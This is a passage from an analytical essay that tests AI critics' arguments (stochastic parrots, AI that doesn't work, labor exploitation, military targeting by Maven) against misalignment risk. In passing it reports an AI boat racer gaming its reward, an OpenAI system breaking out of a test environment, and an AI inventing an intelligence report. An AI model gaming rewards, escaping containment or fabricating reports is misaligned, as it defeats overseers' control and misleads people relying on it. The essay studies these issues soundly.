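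The title of that newsletter claims more than the investigation found. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg about several failures: bad intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the US reporting, the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

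Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about a target. But a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

It remains unclear how much the AI contributed. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a human made the final decision. Both can be true. A thousand targets in a day is one every minute and a half. Many officers would have shared the work, but a person approving targets at that pace has to accept much of the information without checking it.

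The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its inquiry. It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Newsweek wrote on November 26 that the Pentagon had still not released them.

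Armies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used old maps and picked the wrong building. In Minab, the combination of speed and officers' belief that the software was checking its own inputs may be new. That fits the critics' argument closely, because the harm required only that officials trust the system. No published account suggests that Maven pursued an aim of its own. The accounts also don't show the kind of dependable AI workforce described in the easy-alignment argument.

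### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Maven was reportedly running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

Meanwhile Anthropic, which also supplied the Pentagon, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the military shut a supplier out of its contracts.

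The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

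The critics often speak of companies and states as one center of power. In her 2024 speech, Whittaker said that companies holding private data will ultimately comply with government mandates. But Anthropic gave the government a reason to punish it and then went to court rather than simply comply, which is hard to explain if companies and states always want the same thing.

But Anthropic had sold its model to the military before their dispute, and it objected to two uses of the model, not to military use in general. Other suppliers were also available, and a government that can switch suppliers doesn't need any particular one to agree. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), a podcast episode on contractors in war and policing, covers Claude, Elon Musk's Grok and Flock, which makes cameras that read license plates. Anthropic could also have dropped its limits later,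 just as Amazon could end its pause on selling face recognition to the police.

On balance, this looks like a state overruling a company, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that the two act as one. It supports a more careful version, that companies build surveillance capacity and then cannot decide alone who uses it. In either case, Americans whom the military might watch have little say except through Congress and the courts.

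The dispute also shows that the phrase "AI that obeys its operator" doesn't specify who the operator is. Anthropic, which trains Claude, and the Pentagon, which uses it, wanted it to do different things. The government in effect argued in court that a model still under its maker's influence might not reliably obey its user.

### Does AI safety build surveillance?

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, makes a related complaint about AI safety itself. In *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), an interview published on November 25, he argued for watching AI models instead of the people who use them. He said AI companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called this a "machinery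 of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it.

The claim about size is hard to check, since Google and Meta have tracked billions of people for years. But people tell chatbots things they would not type into a search box, partly because a chatbot feels private. Marlinspike has a commercial interest here, because he runs Confer, a chatbot service that competes on privacy. Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem* describes how Confer encrypts a conversation before it leaves the user's device and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the server.

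His alternative is to train many narrow models that each recognize one kind of bad behavior, and use them to check the general ones. The interviewer, Tyler Cowen, brought up a recent case in which an OpenAI system had broken out of a test environment, and asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts. Marlinspike said it does. He comes from privacy engineering rather than the fairness and accountability tradition, and unlike most of the critics, he treats model misbehavior as worth monitoring.

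The usual reply is that somebody has to detect dangerous misuse. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, notes that criminals already use AI to break into financial networks and that OpenAI had disrupted an Iranian disinformation operation. Users might later use AI to design a virus or attack a power grid. These fears have led to proposals to require AI companies to monitor and report misuse. De Mello Barreto thinks these proposals need careful scrutiny.

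Marlinspike's alternative addresses only part of this. Checking models for bad tendencies might catch one that deceives its users, but the user with the virus may be working with a model that has no bad tendencies. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a patient user can split the project into questions that each look harmless, and someone has to look across many conversations to notice the pattern. The case for monitoring users is stronger when models obey them more readily.

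That case does not justify unlimited monitoring. A law could make companies delete conversations quickly unless a reviewer had flagged them, and could require the police to get a warrant before reading any. Confer rules out even this limited monitoring, because Marlinspike says he cannot read his customers' chats. Confer's model could refuse to help with a virus, but Marlinspike would not know that anyone had asked.

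## Labor: the argument from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, AI Now described a gap between the people who profit from AI and those most likely to suffer from it. This gap often separates employers from workers, and the critics say that AI widens it in three ways. Technology companies build AI with low-paid workers whom their customers never see. Employers use software to schedule, score and pay their staff. Employers also replace workers with AI, or threaten to.

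### The people who label the data

AI models learn partly from examples that people have labeled. People have to mark the pedestrians in thousands of videos before a car can learn to avoid them, and read and tag abusive text before a chatbot can learn not to produce it. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) profiles Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan who has labeled data for eight years.

Mwaura has mostly worked for outsourcing firms rather than for the technology companies that use the labels. SOMO's *Kenya* explains that these firms, along with websites that hand out small tasks to freelancers, act as intermediaries between the workers and the companies. The technology company decides how much work to send and what to pay for it, while the outsourcing firm hires people and handles their complaints. Workers who want a raise have to ask the outsourcing firm, which risks losing its contract if it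 charges the technology company more.

The best-documented case is Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, which 404 Media says worked for Meta, OpenAI and many other technology companies. The financial education site Serrari Group reports that a 2022 TIME investigation found Sama's Facebook content moderators earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. Sama's staff also took home less than $2 an hour labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which wanted a filter for ChatGPT.

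Sama claimed that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Vota (2026) questions this in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. A job can pay more than any other local job and still pay badly for the work it involves. Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that rates employers, gave Sama 3 points out of 10 in 2025, after recording 22 changes or new commitments over two years. Sama earned its points for pay, conditions and contracts, and none for management or worker representation.

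Nobody knows how typical Sama was. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* describes pay in this kind of work as generally far below standard, but notes that hard data is scarce.

DAIR, Gebru's institute, helps run the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. Mathenge's documentary *Data Workers Organizing* covers conditions at Sama and the founding of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Kinyua's *Organizing Across Borders* describes how Kenyan labelers formed the Data Labelers Association, which she leads. Contributors are often organizers, so their accounts are better evidence of what can happen in this work than of how often it happens.

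Joan Kinyua told the AI Now Institute that technology companies treat labeling as entry-level or temporary work and use this to justify poor conditions. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that her association wants collective bargaining agreements with the outsourcing firms. Even with such agreements, the firms' clients could still take their business elsewhere.

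Developers also need this kind of labor to control how their models behave. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer, which is a large part of alignment in practice. A chatbot may refuse to write abuse partly because a worker in Nairobi read a lot of it. Critics can therefore object to data work without assuming that AI is easy to control, since some of the workers they defend do the difficult work of controlling it.

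### Sama's collapse

In 2022 a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Meta and Sama in Kenya. According to SOMO, he argued that outsourcing let Meta distance itself from its responsibilities as an employer. Meta's lawyers replied that a Kenyan court could not try the company because it was not registered in Kenya. The court rejected this argument in February 2023, and an appeal court dismissed Meta's appeal in September 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

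The moderators have still not had a trial. Settlement talks in one case collapsed, and the moderators' lawyer accused the companies of buying time. Sama said it was disappointed and had reached agreements with about 60 moderators outside the talks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reports that the court postponed a ruling in two of the cases in February 2026, which delayed the trial again.

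Sama stopped moderating content in 2023, giving up a Meta contract that TIME valued at $3.9 million in 2022. Cori Crider, whose legal group Foxglove supported Motaung, accused Meta of dropping Sama just as moderators were organizing, while Meta said that Sama had decided to leave. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama went on labeling data for Meta until April 2026, when Meta ended that contract and Sama announced more than 1,000 layoffs. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* gives the exact number of redundancy notices as 1,108.

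Shortly before this, journalists had reported that workers at Sama were reviewing footage from Meta's camera glasses and that the work often traumatized them. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on March 31 that it was investigating. HapaKenya (2026) mentions speculation that Meta left to escape the scandal, but gives no proof.

Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) that Sama told its creditors in November 2026 that it was winding down and selling its assets, and that it blamed lawsuits. Sama had also lost a major client seven months earlier, which a defender of the industry would overlook by concluding that the workers who sued destroyed their own employer. That client could leave without paying severance to any labelers itself.

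The plaintiffs want more than $1.6 billion in total, and HapaKenya reports that legal experts expect the cases to continue. A company in liquidation can't pay that much, so whether the plaintiffs could collect it depends largely on whether Meta is liable for conditions at its contractor. The Kenyan courts have decided only that people can sue Meta in Kenya.

### Pay set one worker at a time

Software manages many workers who never label data. It assigns their shifts, rates their work and sometimes sets their pay. It may also help employers choose whom to dismiss. According to Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*, 26 Meta employees allege that the company used AI to target them for layoffs. The judge indicated that most of them would not get an immediate order to stop the layoffs.

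The best-known account of pay-setting comes from Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) is based on her several years of research on ride-hail drivers. Dubal defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying people different amounts for similar work, using a formula that they can't see and that keeps changing, based on data about demand, location and each person's behavior. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination in the Gig Economy*, she writes that the company may pay as little as the system calculates a worker will accept. "Discrimination" here means treating individuals differently, whether or not race or sex is involved.

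Kala (2025) compares individualized pay to first-degree price discrimination, long studied by economists, in which a seller charges each customer the most they would pay. An employer doing the reverse would pay each worker the least they would accept.

In an example with invented numbers, two passengers each pay $20 for the same kind of trip. One driver, Ana, won't drive for less than $12, but another, Ben, would accept $8 because his rent is due.

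| Illustration | Ana's pay | Ben's pay | What the company keeps of the $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate, high enough for both drivers | $12 | $12 | $16 |
| Individual rates | $12 | $8 | $20 |

The company's $4 gain comes entirely from Ben, who earns a third less than Ana because he needs the money more. The software doesn't have to be very accurate. If it overestimates Ben's minimum and offers him $10, the company still saves $2. If it offers $7 and he declines, it can offer more. Both responses give it more information about him.

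Individual rates can also help workers. Suppose Ana wouldn't drive for less than $15. A single rate of $15 would leave the company only $10 from the two trips, so it would do better to offer $8, keep $12 from Ben's trip and leave the other passenger waiting. With individual rates, Ana gets work and Ben is no worse off. In both cases, the objection remains that the drivers can't see the formula. Ben doesn't know that Ana gets more, and they have no common rate to bargain over.

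Bonuses make a driver's income even harder to predict. In Dubal's *The House Always Wins*, a driver called Domingo is one trip short of the 96 he needs for a $100 Uber bonus. In some weeks the app offers him no bonus, although his friends get one. Dubal compares this kind of work to gambling.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far companies set pay in this way. Two brothers who drove for Uber sat in the same room with their apps open and saw nearly identical jobs, but one got slightly better offers (WFDD, 2023). They could only guess why, and a test with two drivers can't rule out harmless causes. Uber, which alone has the data that could settle the question, denies that it bases fares on individual drivers' behavior.

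Workers have occasionally forced an employer to reveal what goes into its formula. Unionized IBM employees in Japan complained in 2020 that the company wouldn't explain how it used AI to evaluate staff and decide on raises. After a labor commission investigated, IBM agreed to tell the union which 40 categories of data it used, according to Fordham Law News. American gig workers rarely have a union that could do the same. Dubal considers the practice legal in the United States if it doesn't break minimum wage or antidiscrimination law.

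Reclassifying drivers as employees would give them a minimum wage, overtime and the right to form a union, but Equitable Growth points out that companies could still personalize any pay above the minimum. In the 2025 report *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages*, AI Now and several allied groups call on lawmakers to ban the practice outright. Wells (2026) cites the report in testimony.

### "Uber for nursing"

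Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda studied this model in health care, where apps such as CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey and ShiftMed let hospitals and nursing homes fill single shifts with freelance nurses. Their *Uber for Nursing* (2024) draws on interviews with 29 nurses and nursing assistants who used such apps. According to the AI Now Institute's *Primer on Gig Nursing* (2026), the interviews took place between November 2023 and September 2024 as part of a Fairwork project in 39 countries.

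Gig nurses have to bid for shifts on apps, according to The Good Men Project, and researchers found that the apps encourage them to accept less pay. The nurses could not be sure when they would work, how much work they would get or what it would involve. The companies took little or no responsibility for their safety. Some nurses started in unfamiliar workplaces without any orientation, which can also endanger patients. The Lever cites a 2023 study that linked gig nursing to more medical errors.

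Twenty-nine interviews can show how the apps cause these problems but not how common they are. The researchers had no comparison group of nurses with ordinary jobs, who also complain about understaffing and rigid schedules. Some nurses presumably choose the apps because the apps let them turn down a shift.

The companies often promote their scheduling software as AI, Common Dreams notes, but an auction that gives each shift to the lowest bidder requires little intelligence. Its power comes from many nurses bidding separately for work that a few apps distribute. Wells, Pinto and Ustek Spilda's *Uber for Nursing Part II*, which the AI Now Institute published in April 2026, turns to the companies' efforts to loosen state rules on health care staffing. The ten most prominent platforms had raised about $1.4 billion from investors, according to the institute, so they can afford a lot of lobbying.

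### Can AI fail at a job and still take it?

The critics often say that AI doesn't work as advertised, but they also warn that people will lose their jobs to it. These claims seem contradictory, because employers would apparently have no reason to replace workers with AI that can't do the work.

They reply that employers act on what they believe about AI. A manager who trusts a sales pitch can dismiss a support team before finding out that the chatbot gives customers wrong answers. Even one who doubts the pitch can mention it in pay negotiations, because workers who think a machine might replace them are less likely to insist on a raise. A publisher can also replace a translator with someone paid less to correct machine translations. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI is more likely to make people's jobs worse than to eliminate them.

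In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The union said that calls were increasing, and within weeks the bank admitted its mistake and reversed the cuts. Without a union, the staff might have lost their jobs for good.

The case also shows that the critics' reply doesn't explain how employers could permanently replace a large share of the workforce. An employer who dismisses people the software can't replace will have longer queues and angrier customers, and competitors who kept their staff can take its business. This could take years if the customers have nowhere else to go, as with a welfare agency or a dominant company. But permanent replacement on that scale requires AI to do the work, so a critic who predicts it must assume, much as the easy-alignment argument does, that AI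 will be capable and do what employers want.

The claim that AI doesn't work has also become harder to defend. On one test of software engineering, the best score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Critics can still reasonably point to particular products that fail, but they can no longer reasonably say that AI is generally unable to do skilled work.

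### Who stopped hiring young people?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to examine whether AI is replacing workers. The data come from ADP, a large American payroll company, and cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month between January 2021 and June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks, as rated by GPT-4.

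They found no sign of mass job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, rather than dismissing more.

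The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. This suggests that AI is doing some of junior staff's work, although managers who merely expected AI to do that work would probably cut the same jobs first. Base pay hardly changed, so the study offers little evidence that employers are using AI to bargain wages down. But *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, notes that base pay leaves out bonuses. The sample also includes only full-time employees, and freelancers' pay is probably easier to cut.

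Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, called the AI explanation flawed in a response to an earlier version of the study. Google has an obvious interest in people not blaming AI, though this doesn't make its economists wrong. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for exposure to rate increases, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that higher rates made companies stop hiring.

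French evidence shows a similar pattern in hiring but a less dramatic one in total employment. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The difference amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not clearly differ between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. People may be keeping their jobs because there are fewer openings, which would weaken their bargaining position, but the hiring figures alone can't confirm this.

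Neither the American nor the French study can separate jobs that AI already does from jobs that employers expect it to do soon. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that, in a business survey, 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those using it had seen productivity gains. They also report that the firms expected larger gains and a moderate loss of jobs over the next three years. Some may already be hiring fewer people in anticipation, as the critics' reply would predict. But the firms that cut back on hiring could also be the ones where AI is already doing the work, and the survey doesn't match its answers to hiring records.

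## 2020 to 2022: why the critics do not see AI as something that could turn on people

The critics doubt that AI can take over people's jobs, and for similar reasons they doubt that it could turn on people. Much of their reasoning goes back to a few papers from 2020 to 2022. Bender and her co-authors argued that language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce language without understanding it. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies accountability in AI, argued with colleagues that many AI products don't work. Gebru and others object that phrases like "the AI decided" hide the people who built the system.

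### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) asked whether a system could learn what language means from text alone. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the paper grew out of a 2018 argument on Twitter. Its argument relies on a thought experiment.

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English and can't see either island. After listening long enough, it can predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

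Small talk goes well because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus can't build it because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it satisfies A by answering "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in response to similar messages. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help, because a useful answer requires knowing what sticks and bears are.

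Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with an intention that people use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. Text contains only the expressions, which they call form. A system trained on form alone has only one half of each pair, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller apply the same reasoning to computer code. They think a model that had read all the Java programs on GitHub without ever seeing what any program does when it runs could not work out a program's output. But they accept colleagues' objection that this code includes unit tests, which state what a program should produce from a given input. A learner that could recognize and interpret those tests would have some access to meaning. Bender and Koller also exempt systems that learn from labeled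 examples, such as passages with questions and correct answers.

These concessions matter much more now than in 2020 because developers no longer train models only to predict text. They also train them on people's ratings of answers, captioned pictures, and programming tasks in which the model runs its code and is rewarded if the tests pass. The octopus had no training like this. Bender and Koller may still be right that today's models don't understand language, but their argument doesn't establish it.

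The argument also led them to a false prediction. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never continued with "eight". They argued that such problems were beyond any model that learns only from text. But in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, a much larger model trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy after seeing some worked examples.

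Bender and Koller could answer that a system can do sums without understanding them. They considered a similar case in translation. If a model trained on unpaired texts in two languages one day matched the best systems, they wrote, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This answer preserves their claim about understanding, but then nobody can use the claim to predict what AI will be unable to do.

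### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. Google had tried to keep its name off the paper. In 2019, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By 2021, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

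Bender and colleagues objected to the environmental effects of this growth. They cited an estimate that one training procedure, including an automated search for the best design, had released 284 tons of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tons a year. They also argued that a bigger collection of text isn't necessarily more diverse, since young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet, and that developers can't properly document the contents of such a huge collection. Gebru was still making the point about diversity in 2026, when she said in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* that the internet "represents hegemonic views".

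If the octopus argument is right, more text can't supply meaning, because it is only more form. It does make the output more fluent, which Bender and colleagues think is dangerous because readers automatically imagine an author and guess what that author meant, even when there is no author. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to probability, with no reference to meaning. They call it a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

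One of the critics' examples shows how fluent output can hurt someone without hostile intent. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

The paper is about harms like this and does not discuss misaligned aims, but its account of language is hard to reconcile with them. If a model's text expresses no intention, a chatbot that writes "I want to escape" is producing words that often appear in stories about robots rather than reporting a wish, and the reader imagines a mind behind them. On this account, the only aims belong to the people who wrote the training text, built the model or are using it.

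### Can a system have aims without understanding?

A language model could have aims even if it understands nothing. Bender and colleagues deny that a model has communicative intent, meaning something it wants to tell a reader. A chess program has no communicative intent either, and it doesn't know what a king is, but it steers toward checkmate and searches for another route if its opponent blocks one. Safety researchers' argument about misalignment requires only this behavioral kind of aim, in which a system's actions keep pushing toward some outcome when circumstances change.

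An aim of this kind can also differ from what the designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for scoring points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same targets. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players (Clark and Amodei, *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, 2016).

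The critics could correctly reply that the boat "wanted" points only as water "wants" to run downhill, and that people chose to reward points. But neither fact would help somebody stop the boat. If a similar program controlled something more important, people would need to know how it would behave when they tried to switch it off, and they couldn't learn that from a theory of meaning.

The parrot argument was also more convincing for the models of 2021. GPT-3 produced some text and stopped. An agent looks a lot more like the chess program, because it runs a command, checks the result and tries something else if the command failed, perhaps for hours.

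The argument is still useful as a warning about evidence. A chatbot's statement that it longs for freedom is weak evidence that it does, since its training text describes many machines that long for freedom. A model's actions are better evidence of whether it has unintended aims.

### Products that don't work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues offered a more practical reason for setting misalignment risk aside. They argued that many AI systems fail at their jobs, so people should worry about that before worrying about AI that works too well. From a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures into four classes.

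| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No suitable data exists, or the idea itself makes no sense | Researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict criminality from people's faces |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out safeguards | Idaho based a formula for disability assistance on historical records after discarding two-thirds of them, largely because of errors |
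| Failures after deployment | Real conditions differ from the tests, or somebody attacks the system | Google's search engine, asked what to do during a seizure, listed things not to do |
| Communication failures | The seller exaggerates what the product can do | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping, but human accountants did most of the work |

Some of these failures ruined people's lives. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to find immigrants who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classified 97% of the tests as invalid or questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results but began canceling visas anyway. Experts' estimates of the error rate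 ranged from 1% to 30%.

Raji and colleagues also criticized fellow critics of AI. They borrowed the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, who uses it for criticism that repeats inflated claims about a technology and so reinforces them. For example, people who audit hiring software often check whether it selects enough applicants from protected groups, but rarely ask whether it can identify good employees at all. If it can't, the employer should stop using it rather than try to make it fair.

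They called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature". In their view, it presumes an industry that can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective and only has to choose the right one. Their cases suggested that no such industry existed. They thought developers often couldn't get a system to do what it was advertised to do, which is nearly the opposite of saying that alignment is easy.

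But safety researchers don't assume such an industry. Many of them worry because developers can state an objective clearly and still get a system that pursues something else. The boat in CoastRunners failed at racing but was excellent at collecting points, which shows that a system can be bad at its intended job and good at another. These researchers fear the same kind of failure in a more capable system.

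Raji and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, so their cases show the many ways AI can fail but not how often it does. Some of the systems were simple formulas without machine learning, which nobody could use to predict what a language model would be able to do four years later.

Their classification has been useful to safety researchers too. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a government-commissioned review, reproduced it in a chapter on malfunctions that also discusses loss of control.

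### What AI could do by late 2026

When Raji and colleagues called the fear premature, they were making a claim about timing, and AI has changed enormously since 2022.

Mathematics is a good test of the parrot account, because a formal proof doesn't depend on a generous reader. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language called Lean, and a program then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however fluent the text is. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems, along with a version for Lean. The proof is hard to describe as haphazard stitching. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

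AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some do far longer jobs, including writing large programs that won't run if the code merely looks right. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described supervising Anthropic's Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still deny that the models understand anything. A Lean proof is a string of symbols that follows rules, so the octopus might have become superb at Lean. But then a lack of understanding puts no obvious limit on what a system can do, so critics can't use it to dismiss the idea of very capable AI. The claim that it is premature to worry because AI doesn't work has held up less well. It was reasonable in 2022, but it is no longer true of the systems that safety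 researchers worry about.

A model that can prove a theorem can also invent a fact in a report, so these kinds of failure still apply. But a capable agent that makes mistakes isn't obviously safer than one that doesn't.

### How the critics describe AI now

The critics have changed their description of AI very little. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. In May 2026 their podcast, which mocks AI hype, covered Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk. The show notes for the episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), describe his "descent into doomerism".

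Gebru published her book *Deep Unlearning* in 2026. That October, she said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that AI executives were selling "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent ones. She gave the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 a fuller account in *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), saying that companies have added a lot to their models since GPT-3 but that the models are still stochastic parrots underneath. Even when they produce a true statement, nobody can count on it being true.

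Gebru's main example was a recent report that a military AI system had wrongly identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. A US patrol crew was about to board the ship when officers discovered that an AI had written the intelligence report and that it was wrong. Gebru said that two countries had nearly gone to war over something a chatbot made up. The incident is good evidence that AI is too unreliable for this use, but much weaker evidence about what AI can't do, because people with full understanding also write false intelligence reports.

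澎湃新闻 also asked her about researchers who had left AI companies and warned that models were improving themselves or might truly understand things. She doesn't accept such claims from anyone in the industry unless they publish a paper with data and code and give other scientists time to check it. That rule is sensible for rumors about secret models, but the Lean proofs satisfy at least part of it, because anyone can run the checker without trusting OpenAI, though outsiders can't examine how the company trained the model.

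In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru complained that she has to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that they then ask how she knows. She thinks they should be asking someone else. People who predict a machine god should indeed have to make the case for it, but misalignment risk requires only a system that can do serious damage and that people can't stop in time.

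### Who answers for the software?

Gebru's other argument doesn't depend on how capable AI is. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a September 2026 interview with WIRED (quoted in Moskovitz 2026). When a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient. She thinks they should react the same way when a company announces that its model "went rogue".

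In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues had already warned that machine-made text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. Gebru gave 澎湃新闻 the example of a chatbot saying something dangerous to a child and the company arguing that the chatbot said it, not the company. In the case of the merchant ship, she would hold the company responsible if it had advertised the system misleadingly or sold it for a purpose it didn't suit. She would also blame anyone who prepared to act on the report without checking it.

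Air Canada has already tried something close to this excuse. Its chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts for bereaved travelers, and the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt. Raji and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission can also use existing law against sellers who make misleading claims about a product, without proving that they meant to deceive anyone.

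The critics' argument that companies are responsible for their AI systems is their most durable one, because a better model doesn't make its maker any less responsible. But it isn't really an argument against misalignment risk. The law often makes owners pay when their dog bites someone, even though the dog has its own aims and the owner didn't want it to bite. Similarly, a company could be fully to blame for an AI system that pursued aims nobody had given it. It might be even more to blame if it had known it couldn't control the system.

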